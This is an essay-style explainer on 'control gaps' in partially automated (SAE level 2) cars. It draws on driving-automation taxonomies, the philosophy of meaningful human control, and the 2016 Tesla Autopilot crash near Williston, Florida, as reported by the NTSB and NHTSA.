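# Control gaps between drivers' intentions and automated operation in partially automated vehicles

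## What partial automation takes over and what it leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. Someone using such a system may not touch the pedals for an hour, but is still the driver and, like drivers generally, still wants to arrive safely. In 2019 the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio argued that this arrangement can leave a control gap, in which the driver has stopped pursuing the aim of arriving safely by driving, and the makers have not built the vehicle to pursue it reliably instead. Judging that argument requires knowing which parts of driving the system takes over, and engineers have a fairly exact vocabulary for describing them.

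### The SAE levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE International first issued the document in 2014 and published the latest revision in September 2026.

The taxonomy starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a person or machine must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task's six parts are steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Monitoring and responding are together called *object and event detection and response*. The task does not include deciding where to go or when to leave.

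*Fallback* is the response when the automation fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions that the automation can handle. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the makers intend a feature to work. SAE International's 2018 edition gives the example of a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings.

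A feature's level, from 0 to 5, records how its maker has divided these jobs between the person and the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to objects and events | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No automation |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Limited conditions |
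| 2 | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person, usually after an alert | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

Each automation level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car may offer a level 2 motorway feature and a level 4 parking feature. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intention, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. The level describes what the driver is supposed to do, so the driver's actual conduct cannot change it. According to EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a page on an electric-car site, someone who neglects the road still has the role of driver, and looking away does not turn level 2 into level 3.

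At level 2, the system continuously steers and controls speed at the same time. It also detects some objects, which it must do to keep its distance from the car ahead, but SAE International notes that it cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver has to handle those. For example, in adaptive cruise control tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, the Jaguar I-PACE's assistance avoided moving vehicles but failed to respond to stationary ones.

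To cover such events, the driver must *supervise*, which SAE International defined in 2018 as monitoring the feature, responding when it acts inappropriately and completing the rest of the driving task. The driver also decides when to switch the feature on and off, and must take over the whole task immediately whenever the situation requires it. SAE International's 2026 revision drops the label "partial driving automation" and describes level 2 as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary".

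### One motorway trip at level 2 and at level 3

A driver travelling from a small town to a distant city might do all the driving in town, then set a speed and switch on a level 2 system on the motorway. EVKX's *Highway and Interurban Assist Systems* lists what a capable system can include: adaptive cruise control, which accelerates and brakes to hold a following distance; lane centring; map data on bends and exits; and lane changes that the car makes by itself or after the driver confirms them.

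A partially automated car may make every small correction for half an hour, then get too close to a van in a bend, and the driver has to notice this and brake. *Active Driving Assistance*, from the driver-education site My Car Does What, advises against using these systems in construction zones or severe weather, but the car will not necessarily enforce that advice. Under SAE International's definitions, level 3 and level 4 features monitor the limits of their operational design domain and prevent operation outside it. The definition of level 2 has no such condition, so the driver has to switch the system off in time.

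A lorry has broken down in the lane past the roadworks. If the system does not detect the lorry, it may give no warning, an error that researchers call a silent failure. The driver must then see the lorry and brake or steer around it. The driver takes the wheel again at the exit and drives the last few kilometres.

Cars differ in what they do when the driver gives no sign of still supervising. Some level 2 vehicles brake to a full stop, while the Jaguar that Euro NCAP tested withdrew its steering support and kept the adaptive cruise control running.

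If the same car has a level 3 motorway feature, the feature performs the entire driving task while it is on, including detecting the van and the lorry, and the person in the driver's seat does not need to supervise. SAE International calls this person a *fallback-ready user*. If the roadworks lie outside the feature's domain, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user prepares to respond. The user then drives on or brings the car to a safe stop. If the user fails to respond, some vehicles will stop in their lane with the hazard lights on. SAE International also expects the user to feel and respond to a broken suspension part that pulls the car hard to one side, even without an alert.

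The two trips differ in who has to notice that something is wrong. At level 2 it is the driver, while at level 3 it is the system, which has to detect nearly everything that happens on the road and leave time for a response. At level 4 the person could have slept through the roadworks. Researchers do not always follow these distinctions. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) group levels 1 to 3 together as low automation and assign the monitoring to the driver in all three, which fits level 2 but not level 3 as SAE International defines it.

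### Michon's three levels of the driving task

The SAE levels classify features by who does the work of driving. An older scheme, from the Dutch psychologist John Michon, divides that work into strategic, tactical and operational levels. Most authors cite Michon's 1985 paper, though *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces the idea to a 1971 inaugural lecture.

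Strategic effort is planning a trip, which means deciding whether to go, when, and by which route, such as the motorway rather than the coast road. Tactical effort concerns manoeuvres in traffic, such as deciding to overtake a lorry. Operational effort consists of the quick corrections to wheel, brake and accelerator that keep a car in its lane or clear of a sudden obstacle. The British standards body BSI, in *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), adds Michon's time scales, in which operational functions take place over milliseconds and tactical ones over seconds.

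*Operational control* is the moment-to-moment control of steering, braking and acceleration. The qualifier "operational" is needed because "control" has separate technical, legal and popular meanings. SAE International avoids saying that a driver "has control" for this reason, and because saying that a driver does not have control may wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority over the vehicle.

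Calvert and colleagues examined three crashes, two of them involving Teslas on Autopilot. They concluded that none of the drivers was in operational control, since none was doing anything with the wheel or pedals that could immediately influence the car's movement. In SAE International's terms, the people in the two Teslas were still driving. The qualifier "operational" is useful here because both descriptions can be correct. Operational control concerns who was moving the car, while SAE's description concerns whose job it was to drive it.

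In Michon's terms, a level 2 system does nearly all of the operational work while it is on, but how much tactical work it does depends on the product. In SAE International's schematic, level 2 automates only the innermost loop of the driving task, which consists of steering and speed control, and the limited detection they require. A system that changes lanes to pass a lorry also performs a tactical manoeuvre, but it still counts as level 2 as long as the driver has to supervise it. The level number is therefore a poor guide to how much of the visible driving a car does.

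The strategic level of driving stays with the driver. SAE International treats the choice of route as the user's even when navigation software picks the roads. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) similarly describes the user as controlling strategic tasks, either directly or by setting the objectives that an automated planner has to meet.

Partial automation also gives the driver new work. In *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018) listed what a newly licensed European driver needs: 128 skills, 254 rules and 64 kinds of behaviour for unfamiliar situations. They concluded that assistance systems take over some skills, such as braking smoothly behind another car, but add more behaviours for unfamiliar situations than they remove, because the driver now has to cooperate with the system,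 understand which of the two is doing what, and judge when it is safe to attend to something else. Most of these additions are part of the driver's "new supervisory task". They found little research to draw on and relied partly on deduction, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any exact count.

### Level 2 systems in use in 2026

Most driving automation on sale is level 2, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). As of August 2026, the *Level 2 automation* page on Cars-Data, a car-information site, listed Super Cruise from General Motors, BlueCruise from Ford, two Tesla systems (Autopilot and the version of Full Self-Driving sold to consumers) and similar products from many European makers. My Car Does What adds Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

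Super Cruise and BlueCruise let the driver take both hands off the wheel on roads their makers have approved for it, while a camera checks where the driver is looking. Full Self-Driving also works on city streets. In 2025, *Rich Autonomous Functions under Driver Supervision*, by the consultancy ABI Research, described systems from Tesla, Mobileye and Nvidia that were to combine urban driving with motorway merges and lane changes, functions that people more often associate with robotaxis.

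The industry often calls such products "level 2+". SAE International does not recognise the term, and an interview in its magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), included the statement "There are no in-betweens!" Carmakers have a commercial reason to add functions without leaving level 2. Because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle, they can start earning money from the technology without exposing themselves to liability, according to ABI Research.

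Instructions to drivers vary much less than the systems themselves. All the systems that My Car Does What names require constant attention, whatever the car can do by itself. At the time of the crashes that Calvert and colleagues studied, Tesla told drivers: "Always drive attentively and be prepared to take immediate action." The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* likewise tells motorists that they are driving whenever a support feature is engaged, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

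Product names and advertising can suggest that a car needs less supervision than it does. Phil Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between supervised and driverless operation, and that drivers who overestimate their car's abilities may not realize they have to pay attention continuously.

The instructions assume that the driver will keep trying to arrive safely, but by supervising instead of steering. That aim applies at all three levels of Michon's scheme. Someone driving by hand acts on it by waiting for fog to clear before setting out, by not overtaking before a bend, and by braking for the broken-down lorry. With a level 2 system on, the driver still decides whether to wait for the fog to clear. Much of the rest depends on what the system's designers foresaw, and on whether the driver notices in time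 when a situation arises that they did not foresee. It is therefore unclear who is pursuing the driver's aim of arriving safely once the system is on.

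## When a vehicle responds to a driver's reasons

A taxi passenger does not steer or brake, and often has no view on the route, but a good taxi driver still does what the passenger wants. Control over a vehicle may therefore not require hands on the wheel. One influential attempt to explain what it does require began in weapons policy. By the mid-2010s, campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and suggested that it could also apply to automated cars.

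### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the common demand for a human "in the loop" is too weak. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or the options to influence what happens. Other people have the power to intervene but cannot use it well, because they are unable to react appropriately at the time or misjudge what the machine can do.

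A stricter notion of control draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind their decision meets two tests. First, it must respond to reasons, so that in enough situations a strong reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. Second, it must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may be unable to go outside, even while knowing that helping is right. That person fails the first test, because the phobia prevents them from acting on a reason they fully recognise.

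Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both tests from a single mind to people and machines acting together. They called their version of the first test *tracking*. A system passes if it is demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate the people from the system's effects.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that brakes for one broken-down lorry may not be tracking the driver's reason for braking. To track that reason, it would also have to brake for a lorry of another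 colour or one standing at an angle, and keep going if the lane were clear. How many such variations it must handle is a matter of judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

None of this requires the car to understand reasons. The "system" in this account includes roads, traffic rules and people as well as vehicles. If an automated car copes badly with cyclists, a city can improve tracking by giving automated cars a separate lane.

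The second condition, *tracing*, concerns the people. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand two things:

- what the system can do, and what effects its use may have;
- that others may legitimately hold that person morally responsible for those effects.

The name "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot drive responsibly at the moment of the crash but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

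Tracing requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how this can fail with a partially automated car. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but passes responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts it but badly overestimates the car, or overestimates their own ability to take over.

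Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) treats them as matters of degree, so a driver, an engineer and a regulator can each have some control over the same car.

### Why Michon's notion of control is too easy to satisfy

Engineers can make little use of tracking until someone specifies which reasons the vehicle should respond to. Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels might seem to provide them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say roughly that, on this view, a person controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and loses control only when it no longer responds to any of these.

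They call this notion "lowly demanding". A person who has merely chosen a destination would count as in control, even if they neither understand nor influence the processes that carry out that choice. The car could then do things that the person would never have decided to do. The notion also applies to software as much as to people. An automated system that steers a car has operational control in Michon's sense, just as a driver does, but only people can answer for a crash.

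This criticism is about using Michon's levels for a purpose they were not designed for. Michon described what drivers do, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves say it is unclear how far his levels amount to a general notion of control. They therefore keep the levels and place them on a longer scale.

### The scale of proximal and distal reasons

The scale draws on the philosophy of action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention. Someone may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. These intentions differ in how distant they are from what the person is doing now. Anscombe also held that people cite an intention to make sense of an action, whereas physical explanations are better at giving its causes. This matters for automated cars because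 a person's reason can make sense of a car's movement even when the person did nothing at that moment to cause it.

Michael Bratman added that an intention about the future is usually part of a larger plan. People tend not to reconsider such a plan, and they rule out options that do not fit it. A driver who has decided to reach the city by noon does not reconsider that decision at every junction. Philosophers call an intention to act now *proximal* and one to act later *distal*. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can also be reasons for action, since they coordinate people's more immediate intentions much as plans do.

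Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main example is a car that steers right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway. She may also intend to get home so that she can go to bed early and be rested tomorrow, as part of her general goal of doing well in her profession. Each of these reasons explains the same turn of the wheel. An explanation of an action can stretch to include more of a person's reasons or shrink to the nearest one, and still be correct. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this the "accordion effect", a name they take from Donald Davidson.

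They then order the reasons from proximal to distal. The most proximal are intentions to steer, brake or accelerate, which correspond to Michon's operational level and do not usually break down into simpler intentions. The plan to drive home is distal and corresponds to his strategic level, and it consists of many smaller intentions about roads, lanes and speeds. Manoeuvres fall between the two.

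Michon's scheme stops at the driver's plans, but the scale continues to laws, social norms and values, so it also covers the reasons of people outside the car. A government expresses its reasons through traffic law, and designers can build theirs into the vehicle. If the car responds to these reasons, the people who hold them also have some control over it.

A reason's place on the scale depends on how close it is in time to the movement and how simple it is. Only the order of the reasons matters. If someone on Earth steers a rover away from a crater on Mars, the rover responds about 14 minutes later, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason for its movement.

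People often have a distal reason without any proximal ones, as when a bus passenger plans to be in town by nine but forms no intentions about braking. A driver using partial automation is in a similar position for much of the trip, except that they can still control the car with the pedals. The control gap arises because the car can respond perfectly to every proximal intention the driver forms and still fail to respond to the plan of getting home safely.

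Reasons at different points on the scale can conflict, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a sample rule for such cases. The car responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their two invented examples, Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog and does not see a wreck in her lane. Her car swerves around it because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely.

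John comes to the same wreck with his car's automation on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. The car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest.

Lucy's car put one of her own aims ahead of another. John's car enforced a legal duty to help by blocking both his intention to accelerate and his plan to go home. By the sample rule, it still tracked the relevant reasons, though these were no longer John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating such cars and that a different rule could leave drivers more freedom. They consider it a normative question which reasons a car should track, and think reasonable people may disagree about the answer.

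### The driver who wants to run a stop sign

Suppose a driver who is late for work approaches a stop sign in a level 2 car that can drive on city streets. The car begins to slow. The driver sees that the junction is empty and wants to drive through without stopping.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires the car to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad purpose. Their example is a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon tracks the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. By the same reasoning, a car that ran the stop sign would be tracking its driver's reasons. However, they expect automated cars to comply with all traffic rules, and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but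 possibly not with a driver's idiosyncratic reading of the rules.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) presents a closer, hypothetical case. At a zebra crossing, there are four levels of people, from lowest to highest: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, drivers, the vehicle's designers, and the road authority. The system gives priority to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every level above it. A pedestrian who crosses lawfully therefore comes first, and a driver who refuses to stop loses operational control. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the driver, who may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian but may not hit them.

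Mecacci and colleagues rank pedestrians' reasons above drivers' because pedestrians are more vulnerable, and they describe this ranking as a normative decision. Proximity doesn't explain it, because they place both groups at a similar distance from the car's behaviour. The scale can order reasons by proximity, but someone still has to decide which reasons take priority.

Under this scheme the car would stop at the sign, since the driver's wish conflicts with the road authority's rule. But Mecacci and colleagues also suggest that a system might allow some speeding, for the sake of freedom, where safety is less at risk. An empty junction at dawn could be such a place. They do not want manufacturers to make that choice alone, because traffic rules are made democratically and a company that programs its cars to break them takes over the legislator's role. They accept that human drivers may sometimes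 break a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to avoid a collision. The driver must have no reasonable legal alternative, must break the rule no more seriously than the danger requires, and must be ready to justify the decision afterwards, so being late for work would not be a good enough reason.

One way to measure tracking is to use the driver's expectations. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. They counted a reason as tracked if the car performed a manoeuvre as the driver expected. In all 21 remarks about braking that felt unsafe, the car had not tracked the driver's reasons. The same was true of 7 of the 26 remarks about braking that felt safe. One of these 7 came from a driver who had never felt unsafe but brakes manually when the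 car does not slow soon enough for a stop sign.

The link between tracking and feeling safe is partly a product of the method, since the expectation and the feeling often came from the same remark. Oddly, the measure also means that if the driver who is late for work expects to go through the stop sign, the car tracks the driver's reasons by running the sign and fails to track them by stopping.

### Reasons that move drivers and reasons they ought to act on

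According to Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, this result depends on an ambiguity in the word "reason". A *motivating* reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on Davidson's account it consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative* reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. Someone who carries an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry it but no normative one.

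People can make this kind of mistake by getting the facts wrong or by failing to treat a fact as a reason. The driver at the stop sign may not know that a cyclist is approaching behind a parked van, or may see the cyclist and not treat that as a reason to stop. In both cases the driver has a motivating reason to go and a normative reason to stop.

Moving along the scale does not remove the problem because, as Veluwenkamp points out, both kinds of reason occur at every distance from the action. A driver's plan for the whole evening can be as mistaken as the decision to accelerate, so a car that puts distal intentions first may only help the driver carry out a larger mistake.

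Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the condition comes from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, which are meant to explain why, for example, people with an irresistible addiction are not responsible for taking the drug. Such people act on motivating reasons, since they crave the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy the craving, but they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop. If responsiveness to motivating reasons were enough for control, these people would have control. A theory of meaningful human control that relies on this tradition therefore has to use "reasons" in the normative sense as well.

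The argument works well against later versions of the theory. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, for instance, explicitly count "all intentions, goals and plans" as reasons. The argument is less decisive against the 2018 version, which refers to *moral* reasons that are *relevant* and states that deciding what is relevant means choosing norms and values. But that version also lets the commander's wrong reasons satisfy the tracking condition, so it was already ambiguous about which reasons count.

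The objection also affects the control gap, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe in terms of the driver's own intentions. Most drivers intend to arrive safely and also have good reason to, so what they intend and what they have reason to do usually agree, but the two can differ for unusual drivers. Someone who wants to race a friend to the coast may switch on a system that keeps to the speed limit. This driver has stopped pursuing an aim by hand, and the car was not built to pursue it. This meets the definition of a control gap, although the car lacks nothing it ought to have. A driver who does not care about arriving safely has no such aim to hand over, so under the same definition there is no gap, even if the car is about to hit a broken-down lorry.

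Veluwenkamp's own solution is to keep the scale but use normative reasons, both proximal and distal. A control gap would then exist when the driver no longer acts on the good reasons to arrive safely and the makers have not designed the vehicle to respond reliably to those reasons instead. This gives the right answer for both the racer and the indifferent driver.

It also creates a new difficulty, which Veluwenkamp describes. Some reasons are *agent-relative*: they refer to the person who has them, like a reason to visit someone because she is my mother. Others are *agent-neutral* and apply to anyone, like a reason to make the visit because it would produce happiness. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the reason to avoid hitting the lorry belongs equally to the driver, the engineer and the regulator. The driver then has no separate set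 of reasons, and tracking cannot show who controls the car or is responsible for what it does.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

1. Defenders of the theory can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this commits them to rejecting many versions of consequentialism.
2. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, and find a justification that does not rely on theories of individual responsibility.
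3. They can stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would say what the vehicle should respond to, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp finds the third the most plausible.

Another reply is that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. Some philosophers who hold this view count only the motivations the person would have under ideal conditions, such as thinking clearly and knowing the facts. On their version, the car should stop at the sign because the driver would want it to if they knew about the cyclist, so the reason is still the driver's own. But Veluwenkamp notes that it would still be a mistake for the car to track the driver's actual intentions.

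Veluwenkamp's third option is the reply that best suits the control gap, because the gap concerns control and can be identified without deciding who is to blame. The driver's intention can still play a smaller role by identifying whose aim is at stake when the driver hands over the steering. Normative reasons determine whether the vehicle ought to serve that aim, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's definition does not imply that a car should run stop signs on request. The definition still works for the ordinary driver they had in mind, who wants to arrive safely and ought to want that.

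Normative reasons may not always settle what a car should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this underdetermination is a problem for both tracking and tracing. There might be equally good reasons for a car behind a slow cyclist to wait or to overtake with plenty of room. If so, neither action would fail to track normative reasons, and the driver's preference would be a sensible way to decide between them.

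## The control gap and the argument for it

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduced the idea of a control gap while discussing a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. The brakes and steering worked, and the car would have stopped if the driver had pressed the brake pedal in time. But they argued that this was not enough for meaningful human control, because the driver also had a plan to arrive safely, and the car could not reliably respond to that plan.

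### The definition and its premises

The Tesla, in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's words, was "designed to leave room to control gaps". They mean that its design has the driver sometimes stop realising a general intention by driving, while the car does not always respond to that intention on its own. As an argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The driver has a wider aim, which is to arrive safely.
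2. By giving up operational control, the driver stops realising that aim by driving.
3. The makers have not designed the vehicle to realise the aim reliably in the driver's place.
4. So for as long as this lasts, nothing reliably serves the aim, although every control in the car still works.

The argument needs the driver to go on wanting to arrive safely. What stops is the driver's own work towards it.

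Mecacci and Santoni de Sio grant that a level 2 car responds to each of the driver's proximal intentions. They think this would be enough to show that an "old-timer", a car with no automation, also carries out the driver's plan to get home. That plan can only affect an old car's movement through the driver's small intentions about steering and speed. But a level 2 car keeps moving even when the driver forms no such intentions, so its response to the pedals doesn't show whether it will carry out the plan.

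If "sometimes" and "always" in the definition are read strictly, every automated vehicle has a control gap, even one at level 4, because no car or human driver always avoids crashes. "Reliably" would be more useful, though it leaves open how reliable the vehicle has to be. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write of a car that would respond to plans as reliably as cars now respond to steering and braking, which is a very high standard. An attentive, competent driver on the same road would be a more natural comparison.

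The design of a level 2 car leaves room for a control gap on every trip, but a gap opens only when the driver stops pursuing the aim.

### The crash near Williston, Florida

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

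On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set out for his next one in North Carolina. Fortune (2017) names him as Joshua Brown, a former Navy SEAL. He was driving a Tesla Model S he had bought new the year before, and he was wearing his seat belt.

The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. During those 37 minutes, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed it with a chime six times. It never reached the next warning, a second, louder chime. The longest stretch between alerts with no hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

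About six minutes before the crash, Brown slowed almost to a stop, drove by hand for a few seconds and switched the automatic steering back on. He was now on US-27A, which soon becomes a divided highway with two lanes in each direction. Side roads and private driveways join it directly, so other vehicles can cross its lanes. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves only by ramps. The software did not enforce this restriction and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on US-27A.

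At 4:34 p.m. Brown raised the set speed to 74 mph (119 km/h) in a 65 mph zone. The car recorded no further input from him in the remaining 1 minute and 51 seconds.

A lorry coming the other way then turned left across his side of the highway, towards a side road. The afternoon was clear, the road was dry and the sun was behind the car. The NTSB calculated that after Brown's car came over a slight crest, the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, made its own reconstruction and concluded in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that the lorry should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds.

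Brown did not brake or steer. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed him. It travelled about another 910 feet (277 metres), went through a drainage culvert and two wire fences, broke a utility pole, and stopped in a front yard. The lorry driver was unhurt.

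NTSB investigators found no mechanical fault in the car that could have contributed to the crash. All the brakes gripped when they tested them. They found no evidence that Brown was tired, and tests for alcohol and other drugs were negative. They concluded that he was not paying attention to the road but could not determine why.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to his overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

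### The unseen lorry and the inattentive driver

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio identify two failures in this crash. The car did not detect the lorry. Before that, it had not detected that the driver was unable to intervene, so it took no precaution such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Both points are broadly right, but the investigators' findings change the details.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that the sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and Calvert and colleagues mention an impaired sensor. The NTSB found no such fault and concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

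NHTSA's explanation is that automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and the radar checked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road matched neither the images nor the direction of travel. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers about their emergency braking, and none reported designing a system to brake for crossing traffic in any model year up to 2016.

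This correction strengthens the argument for a control gap, because the third premise concerns what the makers designed the car to do. A broken sensor would have been a repairable malfunction. Instead, a car with no faults could not respond to an ordinary hazard on a road where its driver was free to use the system.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also describe the driver inaccurately. They write that he had not touched the controls for a long time and had not reacted to the car's repeated requests. He had changed the set speed less than two minutes earlier, and he had responded to the warnings, since they never reached the second chime.

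As a fallback, Autopilot would slow the car to a stop in its lane and switch on the hazard lights if the driver ignored the whole series of warnings. But touching the wheel restarted the series, so Brown's brief touches kept the fallback from starting. According to NHTSA, the system also treated use of the speed control as a sign that the driver was engaged. Brown's last input before the crash would therefore have counted as a sign that he was paying attention.

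The car judged the driver's attention by his hands, and this was its real weakness. Driving is mainly a visual task, and the NTSB concluded that pressure on the steering wheel is a poor measure of whether a driver is watching the road. The fallback could deal with a driver who had collapsed, but not with one who occasionally touched the wheel while looking elsewhere. "Unable to intervene" also overstates Brown's situation, because nothing in the investigation suggests that he could not have braked if he had been looking.

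Fixing either failure might have saved Brown. If the car had been able to detect crossing lorries, it could have braked whatever he was doing. It could also have regained his attention or slowed down without detecting the lorry, if it had detected that he was inattentive. Responding to inattention is the more general remedy because engineers do not have to foresee each hazard, but it needs time to work.

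A later crash shows how little time there can be to warn a driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) concerns a Tesla Model 3 that hit a crossing semitrailer at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, killing one person. According to preliminary data reported by Truckinginfo, the driver switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for slightly less than the last eight seconds. A warning given after a minute would come too late in such a case, so the car has to detect the semitrailer.

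Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also describe the Florida crash as a case in which the car failed to detect a conflict between the driver's intention to give up operational control and his intention to arrive safely. Brown could probably have acted on both intentions on a road with no crossing traffic. They conflicted on US-27A because of the system's limits there, so detecting the conflict would have required information about the road and those limits more than insight into Brown's mind. Some of that information was available, since Autopilot already used map data to classify roads.

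### Testing the definition on other cases

A definition based on one crash may not fit other situations. The table shows how the definition applies to six situations, assuming the aim in each is safe arrival.

| Case | Is the person pursuing the aim by driving? | Does anything else reliably pursue it? | Control gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi passenger | No | Yes, the taxi driver | No |
| Attentive driver using ordinary cruise control | Yes | No | No |
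| Brake failure in a car driven by hand | Yes | No | No |
| Inattentive driver on an uneventful level 2 trip | No | No | Yes |
| Sleeping level 2 driver whose car stops safely | No | Partly | Yes, at least until the car responds |
| Attentive level 2 driver who wants to speed | Yes, by supervising | No | No |

The example of the taxi passenger shows that giving up operational control is harmless in itself. The taxi driver forms the intentions about speed and turns that the passenger does not. If the driver fell asleep, the passenger's aim would not be served, and it would be reasonable to call that a control gap too. For it to count as one, "the vehicle" in the definition has to include its driver, which fits the broad notion of a system in the theory of meaningful human control.

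Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed and does not respond to other traffic, so it serves the driver's wider aim far less well than Autopilot does. But the driver still has to steer, and so has to watch the road. A less capable system can leave a smaller control gap, or none, because the driver has handed over less of the driving.

A related but harder case is someone driving an old car by hand who looks down to read a message. For those seconds, the driver is doing little to arrive safely, and the car cannot take over. If this were a control gap, the term would cover every lapse of attention at the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's wording excludes it, because they require that the driver gives up operational control and that the vehicle's design provides for this. The driver reading the message has not handed over the steering, and the car is not designed to take it over. Shorter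 versions of the definition should keep both requirements.

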